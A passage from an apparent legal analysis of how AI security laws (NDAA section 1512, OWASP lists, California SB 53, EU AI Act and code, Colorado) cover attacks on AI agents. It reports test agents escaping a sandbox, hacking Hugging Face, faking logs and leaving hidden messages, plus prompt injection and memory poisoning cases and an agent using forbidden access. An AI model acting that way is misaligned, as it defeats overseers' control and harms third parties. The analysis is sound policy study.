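Such comparisons need to use the enacted text, because summaries can be wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists "counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks, and unauthorized access" among the risks that the section 1512 policy must address. Of these, only jailbreaks are among the seven threats named in that section. Counterfeit parts and data poisoning appear in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which concerns security requirements for the department's AI contractors. The summary seems to have combined the two sections, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that section 1512 shares one named attack, data poisoning,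 with the AI Act.

Section 1513 also gives data poisoning as an example of a supply chain risk, and section 1512 lists supply chain attacks. Congress therefore probably did not think data poisoning was out of date, and a department would have a weak excuse for ignoring it under section 1512.

A more basic problem is that the two laws are not editions of one list, so the difference between them may not be a sign of age. Warner's 2026 bill, another US list, came seven months after section 1512, and the only attack that both name is model extraction. The bill has more in common with the AI Act, since both name data poisoning and evasion. If two American lists written so close together differ this much, the lack of shared names between section 1512 and Article 15(5) is mainly evidence that drafters choose different words and levels of detail.

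Article 15(5) will bind companies that sell high-risk systems, and they can be fined for a breach. Section 1512 instead instructs a government department to write a policy, which the department can revise without asking Congress to amend the statute. An omission from the American list is therefore less serious than one from Article 15(5).

The department had 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement the policy. It also had to report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August on how well its AI security practices work. Section 1512 does not require it to publish the policy or the report, so the lack of a public copy would not show that it had missed a deadline. The report must identify gaps in existing protection against AI threats, and Congress could use it to judge whether the seven named items were the right ones.

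### OWASP's lists for language models and agents

The longest run of comparable lists comes from outside government, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). This non-profit organisation publishes lists of the ten most important risks in various kinds of software, which security teams use as checklists. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* dates the first full list for language models to August 2023. According to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, the next edition, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August 2026.

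Between the first two, only four of the ten names stayed the same: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain risks and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires. OWASP renamed another four. "Training data poisoning" became "data and model poisoning", "insecure output handling" became "improper output handling", "model denial of service" became "unbounded consumption", and "overreliance" became "misinformation". Counting the last pair as the same risk is the most debatable, because overreliance is a mistake by users, while misinformation is a fault in the model's output. But Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security company, describes the 2025 misinformation entry as mostly about users who trust fluent output too much, which supports pairing them. OWASP dropped insecure plugin design and model theft,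 and added system prompt leakage and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many systems use to look up documents.

The names barely changed after 2025. The 2026 edition keeps nine of the ten, in a different order, and renames "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure", because the system prompt is only one part of the input that the user doesn't see.

| List | Period | Months | Kept | Renamed | Dropped | Added |
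|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bills | May 2024 to July 2026 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| NIST, predictive AI, summary | January 2024 to March 2025 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST, generative AI, summary | January 2024 to March 2025 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| NIST, generative AI, headings | January 2024 to March 2025 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OWASP, language models | August 2023 to November 2024 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
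| OWASP, language models | November 2024 to August 2026 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of change in these figures is too uneven to apply to Article 15(5). OWASP changed six names in fifteen months, then one in twenty-one months. Four pairs of documents are also too few for an average, and they are not independent, since Warner's drafters evidently read NIST.

The last row also understates how much the list changed, because a count of names misses changes in what the names cover. Invicti reports that OWASP widened several entries without renaming them. "Prompt injection" now includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that persist in an agent's memory. "Data and model poisoning" now covers attacks on fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. This is rather encouraging for a legislator, because a broad name can cover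 new variants of an attack without an amendment. But a broad name can also cause disputes, since a vendor may say that it meant something narrower when the law was passed.

OWASP had also started a second list. In December 2025 it published ten risks for agents, and its 2026 list for language models leaves out cases in which a model acts by itself rather than as one component of a program, because the agent list covers them. Much of the new material went into the agent list. That list has had only one edition, so its turnover can't be measured yet, but the example of the recruitment agent shows how much it adds. The department's policy would not bind a private employer, but the wording of section 1512 can still be tested on the same four cases.

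| Test case | Section 1512 | OWASP's list for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden text in a CV | Adversarial prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2. False note in memory | No clear match | Memory and context poisoning |
| 3. Leak through permitted actions | Adversarial prompt injection, data leakage | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 4. Workaround with no attacker | None | Identity and privilege abuse |

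Section 1512 covers the leak in case 3 better than Article 15(5) does, because "data leakage" describes a result and so applies whether or not the agent had permission for each step. Like Article 15(5), it does not clearly cover case 2, because a note that only misstates the employer's policy is hardly a prompt injection. OWASP's agent list has an entry for poisoned memory.

Case 4 matches the OWASP list less closely. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises identity and privilege abuse as agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak inherited credentials or access", which can happen without an attacker. Case 4 would fit if the recruitment agent got into the forbidden database using access it had for another purpose. The list also includes "rogue agents", but Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes these as compromised, and nobody had compromised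 the recruitment agent. OWASP can include cases without an attacker because it lists risks, whereas the two laws address attacks and threats.

### Which attacks belong on a list

For the 2026 edition, OWASP also checked its experts' opinions against evidence for the first time. It collected 7,714 incidents involving language models from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The experts' vote made up three-quarters of each risk's score and the incident data one-quarter. According to Invicti, the experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top in the incident data.

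OWASP (2026) attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard against it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the databases may also miss cases because they mainly record flaws in particular products, while prompt injection exploits a weakness common to nearly all language models. Either way, a legislature that chose its list strictly by recorded incidents would have left out the attack that practitioners worry about most. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, writes in OWASP (2026) that security teams should assume a model will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable limits on what it can reach and do. A rule about permissions would lead a vendor to those limits more directly than a list of attacks would, however current the list.

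None of the items was dropped because the attack had stopped working. OWASP removed "model theft" as a separate entry in 2024, yet Congress named model extraction in 2025 and Warner added "model theft or extraction" in 2026. NIST took evasion out of its summary for generative AI but still devotes a long section to it under predictive AI. Old attacks remain possible as long as people use systems vulnerable to them, and many employers will keep using simple scoring programs. These lists therefore become incomplete as they age, but seldom become wrong.

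Warner's bills use "such as", section 1512 uses "including" and Article 15(5) uses "shall include", so all of these lists are open-ended. As they age, they mostly become less useful as guidance. If the lists were closed, every addition in the turnover table could be a gap in the law.

Article 15(5) is therefore unlikely to look obsolete in December 2027. Data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion are still standard terms in NIST's current taxonomy, and testing for them will remain useful. The list will mainly lack OWASP's names for attacks on agents, such as tool misuse and memory poisoning, which were not yet standard terms when negotiators settled the Act's wording. For an AI recruitment agent bought in 2027, testing for these attacks may well matter more than testing for any on the list.

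## Laws that list harms instead of attacks

"Data leakage", one of the threats in the US defence statute, is a result rather than a method of attack. The term applies whether an attacker causes the leak with a hidden instruction, a poisoned memory or a stolen password. Legislators can write a whole list this way, naming what must not happen without specifying how it might happen, as the AI Act's list of prohibited practices partly does.

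A list of harms is likely to age slowly because methods of attack change more than the harms they cause. Thieves who once picked locks now guess passwords, but their victims still lose money. The drawback is that an engineer who reads "theft" in a law learns what to prevent but not what to test.

The main examples in AI law are recent American state laws on frontier models (the largest general-purpose models) and the EU's code of practice for their developers. They mostly treat the model itself as the possible source of danger, and they bind the company that trained it, whereas Article 15(5) protects a system from attackers and binds the vendor that sells it.

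### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

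1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition combines harms (the deaths and the damage) with a closed list of routes to them, which are the three numbered items. If an agent that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve by mistake and 60 people die, the accident fits none of those routes. The agent has not built a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a human who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder. The risk of such an accident is therefore not "catastrophic" under the California definition, however many people die.

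A second list sets out the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their modification or removal, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

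Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft under the first item only if it led to an injury.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, adopts California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois followed with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. Connecticut's version, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), differs from them in several ways.

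| | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | October 2026 |
| Routes to harm | Three | Three | Two (no "evading control") |
| Definition of cyberattack | None | None | Depends on authorisation |
| Fall in the value of shares | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Deadline for reporting incidents to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | No such duty in the same section |

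The row on shares matters because a serious hack can cut a large company's market value by more than $1 billion in a day. That drop is arguably a loss of property in California, but it does not count in New York or Connecticut.

### A break-in below the threshold

An incident in July 2026 showed how much depends on these thresholds. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the agents escaped their isolated test environment through an unknown flaw in its connection to the internet, inferred that answers to the test might be stored on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and broke into parts of its production systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*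 (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible.

None of this triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relies on Politico's reporting. Hacking another company and escaping a developer's control are close to the second and third routes, but the law covers those routes only when they are tied to mass casualties or enormous losses. A break-in at one company caused far less harm than that.

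The reporting duty for deception comes closer to applying. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like deception against the developer's monitoring, and a test of hacking skill is arguably not "designed to elicit" such deception. OpenAI could reply that the behaviour did not show materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether it did is a hard question, which the developer is the first to judge.

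New York's original text would probably have been easier to apply. It defined a safety incident as an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, and the National Law Review lists critical failures of technical controls among the qualifying events. New York replaced this wording before it took effect. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if the governor had not vetoed it. Wiener has a stake in that claim, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 too.

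SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address risks from internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. But the law does not clearly require developers to report a serious event that happened to hurt nobody.

### Security tests run by agents

Companies often pay security testers to attack their networks. If a person directs the attack, it has meaningful human oversight and falls outside the second route. If the tester leaves an agent running overnight, the phrase "no meaningful human oversight" covers that agent just as it covers a criminal's. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) points out that only the casualty and damage thresholds then keep the authorised test out of California's definition.

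A court might well decide that a test ordered by the network's owner is not an "attack". But California and New York do not define "cyberattack", so the court would have to draw that distinction itself.

Connecticut's statute defines a cyberattack as an event in which someone both gains access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and impairs the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. An authorised test that stays within its agreed limits is therefore not a cyberattack, even if nobody supervises it.

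The Hugging Face incident shows why authorisation is the better criterion. According to KQED, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The agents may have had just as little supervision inside the test environment as outside it, but outside it they were attacking Hugging Face's computers, which OpenAI could not authorise.

Connecticut's wording also has weaknesses. An agent that copies a database and leaves it intact has not committed a cyberattack, because it has impaired neither the database's integrity nor its availability, though the copying might count as theft. The phrase "exceeds granted authorization" raises the same difficulty as case 3, where the agent had permission for each step. The definition also has a narrower use than California's, because it sits in a section that protects employees who report dangers.

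The wording can affect ordinary security work well below the thresholds. According to disclose.io, a developer that must plan for catastrophic cyberattacks will track its model's hacking ability and restrict requests that look like hacking, and a filter often cannot distinguish a researcher from a criminal. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, and its staff turned to an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers. disclose.io acknowledges that such filters existed before the laws, and that any further tightening because of the laws is an inference. Still, a definition based on authorisation gives a developer a reason to ask who owns the target before refusing a request.

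### The EU code's four risks and its open process

The EU's code of practice is voluntary. It offers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a way to comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, which is, roughly, large-scale risk specific to such models. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

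- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

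None of these definitions specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money. The cyber offence entry mentions techniques, such as automated discovery of vulnerabilities, only as examples, so a new technique does not make the entry incomplete.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In doing so, they must consider information about serious incidents and near misses. They then analyse the nature and possible sources of each candidate and identify which are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

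The possible sources fit agents fairly well. They include tool use, autonomous operation, interaction with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", meaning a tendency to act without reasonable regard to legal duties or other people's legally protected interests. Memory is not on the list, but the list is expressly non-exhaustive.

This process could have identified the Hugging Face break-in as a warning about later models, although whether EU duties apply to a model still in testing is a separate question. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the AI Act itself gives relatively little attention. Companies have a motive to find few new risks in their own products, and Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on agents.

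The code is stricter about the four risks it names. For each, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For risks that the signatory has identified itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. As with the attacks in Article 15(5), a regulator will find it easier to enforce duties that cover risks named in the text.

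### The recruitment agent and smaller harms

None of the four test cases would kill 50 people or cost $1 billion, so the state definitions do not cover them. Still, comparing the cases with the listed routes gives almost the reverse of the result under Article 15(5).

Case 4, which Article 15(5) does not cover, is now the best match. An agent that gets into a database its employer has forbidden it to use is evading its user's control, and the definition does not require an attacker. Cases 1 and 2 match no route. The second route depends on whether a human would have committed a crime, so it fits badly when an agent does harm because someone deceived it, as in most prompt injection. In case 3, for example, the agent sends applicants' records to an outsider, but a human assistant whom a stranger had tricked into doing the same would not be guilty of theft.

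The EU code has no fixed threshold, and its examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and personal data protection, but one unfair shortlist is not a systemic risk. Case 1 is also unlikely to qualify because a simple scoring program can make the same mistake, so the risk is not specific to advanced models. Case 3 is more likely to qualify if thousands of employers run agents on the same model and one message works against most of those agents. The duty would then fall on the model's developer, since the code does not bind the recruitment vendor.

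Leaving smaller harms to other laws is defensible. Data protection law already applies to leaked CVs, and a state office that receives reports of catastrophes should not have to sort through unfair rejections. The treatment of small harms that add up to a large one is harder to defend. Suppose an unsupervised agent runs a scam that takes $500 from each of three million people, or $1.5 billion in total. A human who did this would be committing theft by false pretences. But SB 53 requires a "single incident" and does not define the term. A prosecutor could point to the single agent and scheme, while the developer could point to three million separate payments over several months. The developer's reading is at least plausible, because the word "single" must exclude something.

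An agent can also do harm through steps that are each lawful, such as the reading and emailing in case 3. The code handles this better than the state laws because it has no single-incident rule and treats risks that compound or cascade as more likely to be systemic. It still depends on someone at the company noticing the pattern.

### Thresholds and the fears of 2025

One objection is that harm lists age too, because they preserve what worried people when they were drafted. SB 53's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and its three routes closely match those worries. It has no equivalent of harmful manipulation, which the EU code had named two months earlier. Because the two texts appeared so close together, that difference reflects their drafters' different priorities and is weak evidence that harm lists age.

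The numbers are more likely to become outdated. California's $1 billion threshold is not indexed to inflation, so at 3% a year it would be worth about $740 million in today's money after a decade, and the law would gradually cover smaller harms without legislators choosing to expand it. The threshold of 50 deaths is also arbitrary. disclose.io found a threshold of 25 in a New Jersey bill and one of more than 100 in a Michigan bill.

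The computing-power thresholds that decide whose models these laws cover may become outdated fastest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces Illinois's threshold to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that the AI Act's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which may have suited a handful of models when the Act passed, could cover hundreds within a few years.

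California's legislature seems to have expected the same. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's annual report, due from 2028, can recommend changes to any part of that state's law.

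California left out the wrong definition. Its categories of harm have held up well so far, and they described the Hugging Face break-in better than Article 15(5)'s attack names describe a poisoned memory. The thresholds excluded the incident, and they would have done so on the day the governor signed the bill. They had not aged in the ordinary sense, but opinion had changed about how much harm an escaped agent must do before the state should be told.

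The EU drafters expected even their open-ended process to need updates. When the code came out, they asked the Commission to review it regularly, such as every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases.

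## General duties of care and security in AI law

A general duty, unlike a list of attacks, does not become incomplete when a new attack appears, but someone still has to work out what the duty requires of a particular product. Most disputes about general duties are about who does that, when, and who pays for it.

### The four parts of a general duty

A complete statement of a general duty specifies who owes it, which interest it protects, how much care it requires, and what knowledge the law attributes to the person who owes it. For example, a landlord might have a duty to take reasonable care to protect visitors from injury by dangers on the stairs that he knows about or ought to know about. He would breach it by leaving a loose step that any inspection would have revealed, even if he never looked. The duty covers only injury, so he would not breach it if someone stole a bicycle from the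 stairwell.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it protects | Level of care | Knowledge assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Remaining risk must be acceptable | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks |
| AI Act, Article 15(1) | Provider of a high-risk system | The system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "Appropriate" | State of the art (from Article 8) |
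| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | "Adequate" | Not stated |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Developer and deployer of a high-risk system | Consumers, against discrimination | "Reasonable care" | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks |

"Appropriate", "adequate" and "reasonable" differ less than they seem to, since each makes the necessary precautions depend on the size of the risk. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this idea in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. On his formula, a careful person takes a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

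> B < P × L

Suppose an employer spends €10,000 a year in staff time to have a recruiter approve each outgoing email, and that without this step there is a 5% chance each year of a leak that does €500,000 of damage. The expected annual loss of €25,000 exceeds the cost of approval, so reasonable care requires the approval step. EU law does not use this formula, and nobody can estimate the probability of a leak with much confidence when the attacker adapts. Still, the example shows why the same duty can require more of one vendor than of another.

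"Known", "reasonably foreseeable" and "state of the art" refer to different kinds of knowledge. A risk is known if the provider is actually aware of it, and reasonably foreseeable if a competent provider would have found it by looking. "State of the art" mostly concerns defences, and means what the field generally accepts as good practice at the time. That excludes both untried laboratory ideas and practices most engineers have abandoned. A risk can therefore be foreseeable years before anyone has a good defence against it, as prompt injection was.

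### Article 9: a duty to look for risks

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The process has four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
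3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data gathered after the product goes on sale.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks identified in step 1.

A vendor probably has to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as study them. It could argue otherwise because step 4 refers only to step 1, but Article 9(5) calls for reducing the risks identified and evaluated under all of these steps. The question hardly matters for the recruitment agent. Its intended purpose includes reading documents from strangers, so a hostile CV is a risk of normal use. Foreseeable misuse is also a broad category. Under recital 65 of the EU AI Act, it includes use that results from interaction with other AI systems, such as an applicant's own agent writing to the employer's.

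Article 9(5) also ranks the possible measures. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control whatever it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. In case 3, where the agent emails other applicants' records to an outsider, the vendor would first ask whether the agent needs to email unknown addresses. If it does, the vendor could add an approval step or a check on what the agent has just read. A warning in the manual would not be enough alone if a design change was feasible. When the vendor does rely on a warning, it has to consider how much technical knowledge to expect of the customer. Few recruiters would realise that it is dangerous to let an agent both read files and send email.

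"As far as technically feasible" is stricter than Hand's formula because it does not mention cost. Article 9(3) restores some flexibility by limiting the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. If many employers use agents built on the same model, the model's quirks could lead all of them to reject the same person. A single vendor could hardly prevent that harm through design, so Article 9 probably does not make any vendor responsible for it.

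Article 9(3) excludes fewer security risks than it first appears to, because Article 9 still covers risks that a provider can mitigate "or" eliminate. A vendor that cannot make a model ignore every planted instruction can still restrict what the agent does after obeying one. Technical information counts as well, and a good warning reduces most risks at least slightly. A vendor might claim that prompt injection falls outside Article 9 because nobody can fully stop it, but the wording does not support that reading, which would excuse providers from managing the risks that are hardest to fix.

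### Article 15(1) and Article 55(1)(d): appropriate and adequate security

Article 15(1), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It is broader than both Article 9 and the resilience duty in Article 15(5) because it does not mention attackers or foreseeable risks and does not depend on harm to anyone's rights.

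The surrounding paragraphs of Article 15 treat accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity unequally. Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", without naming cybersecurity. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. An employer comparing two recruitment agents can expect to find an accuracy figure for each, but will find a figure for resistance to hidden instructions only if the vendor volunteers one.

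Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). This duty has applied since August 2025 (EU AI Act, *Article 55*), whereas the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Companies may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

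The duty in Article 55(1)(d) protects the model, so it applies most clearly to stolen weights and sabotaged servers. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that it applies whether a provider supplies the model alone or embedded in a product. A developer therefore can't escape the duty by selling its model inside a recruitment agent, but the duty doesn't extend to the agent's mailbox or memory. None of the four test cases involves theft of the model or damage to its infrastructure, so the duty adds little to any of them.

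The Digital Omnibus on AI, published on EUR-Lex, did not amend Articles 9, 15 or 55. Their requirements have changed anyway, because general duties depend on the state of the art, which has changed since 2024.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, was the most prominent American attempt at a general duty for AI. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing.

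The act created a rebuttable presumption for developers and deployers that complied with its detailed requirements and the attorney general's rules. A court would assume they had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Deployers also needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of, among other things, the "latest version" of NIST's AI risk management framework or a comparable one. New guidance could therefore change what the duty of care required without a vote in the legislature.

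Colorado replaced the act before the duty took effect, so no one could find out how well it worked. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act with reservations and that attempts to amend it failed in 2025. The start date was moved from February to June 2026. In April a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit was pending, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

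The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay it. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It relies instead on notices, explanations and a right to human review.

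The 2024 act required developers to tell deployers about "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations, but the new law covers only "known" ones. A developer that never tests its agent's memory may know of no limitations there and so have nothing to disclose. The legislature kept the broader standard in one provision, which requires developers to give notice of an update if they know "or reasonably should know" that it is likely to materially affect the system's relevant outputs or performance.

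General duties remain in Colorado law. The new statute preserves existing remedies, including product liability and anti-discrimination law, and provides that complying with it is no defence to breaking other laws. A rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination, and a court would divide the fault between developer and deployer. But the only duty of care written specifically for AI will probably leave the statute book without a ruling on what it meant. Its general wording kept new attacks from making it outdated but didn't stop a new majority from replacing it, and Article 15(5)'s list of attacks has lasted longer.

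### The test cases under general duties

| Test case | Article 9 | Article 15(1) | Colorado's 2024 duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden text in a CV | Possibly | Yes | No |
| 2. False note in memory | Probably | Yes | Only if the effect is discriminatory |
| 3. Leak through permitted actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Workaround with no attacker | Yes, if it endangers someone's rights | Probably | No |

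The doubts in this table are about whether the law protects the harmed interest, whereas the doubts about Article 15(5)'s list were mostly about the method of attack. In case 1, the cheating applicant takes an honest applicant's place on the shortlist. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation and prohibits discrimination, but losing one place on one shortlist does not clearly infringe either right. The employer also loses a fair comparison of candidates, which Article 9 does not protect. Article 15(1) covers the case more easily because the ranking is inaccurate, regardless of who is harmed.

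Case 2 shows why it is useful to require consistent performance throughout a system's life. An applicant plants a false note about a qualification, and the agent, which ranked applicants correctly in the first week, ranks them wrongly in the fifth. Under this requirement, the vendor cannot defend itself by saying that the system was accurate on delivery, and it does not matter whether the note counts as training data.

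Colorado's 2024 duty would have covered case 2 only if the attack happened to cause unlawful discrimination. The false note could have discriminated by national origin if most holders of the qualification came from one country, but the same attack on an ordinary accounting certificate would have fallen outside the duty. The replacement law may help the victims more. It will entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation of the system's role and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a person who considers the primary evidence and does not simply defer to the output. That reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing that the employer still accepts the qualification. The right to correct personal data would not help, because the false statement is about the employer.

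Article 9 clearly covers case 3, because leaking applicants' records infringes their right to data protection. It covers case 4 just as clearly if the forbidden database contains personal information. It does not matter that case 4 has no attacker, because Article 9 concerns risks from any source. This is its clearest advantage over Article 15(5), which excludes case 4 altogether.

### When a new attack becomes foreseeable

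Usually a researcher first describes an attack, others reproduce it on different products, and eventually a recognised body adds it to a catalogue. No statute in the table specifies which of these stages makes an attack "reasonably foreseeable", but being catalogued is surely enough. OWASP put memory poisoning on its list for agents in December 2025, two years before Article 9 will apply to recruitment systems, so a vendor will not be able to claim in December 2027 that nobody could have expected case 2.

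The answer may come earlier if a court looks at the kind of harm and ignores the details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (House of Lords, 1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The workmen's employer was liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. On the same reasoning, a vendor need not have foreseen white text in a CV to be liable if it could have foreseen that applicants would try to influence the agent through their documents. The case does not bind a court applying the AI Act, but its reasoning suits a general duty, because the duty would in effect be a list of known attacks if a provider had to foresee the exact technique.

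Evidence about a similar product can also make a risk foreseeable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an office vending machine that Anthropic had an agent run in 2025. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. Months later, with better models and a second agent as supervisor, performance improved in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. By then it was plainly foreseeable, even without a named attack, that people would exploit a helpful agent by asking it for things, but foresight alone had not prevented it. OpenAI's published figures on agents that work around barriers likewise put vendors on notice of case 4.

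A smaller vendor may depend on its supplier for such knowledge. Under the Digital Omnibus, if a vendor turns another company's general assistant into a recruitment system, the original provider must tell the vendor about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider had clearly specified that nobody should change the assistant into a high-risk system.

A law can also require providers to respond to misuse they did not foresee once they learn of it. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a system built for other purposes if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that someone has observed or reported. Step 3 of Article 9 has a similar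 function for high-risk systems, and the Commission must publish guidance by September 2027 on monitoring products after sale.

### Who decides what the duty requires

Before selling an AI recruitment agent, the provider makes the first judgement about which risks are foreseeable and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. No outside body normally checks that judgement in advance, because recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and among those uses outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems.

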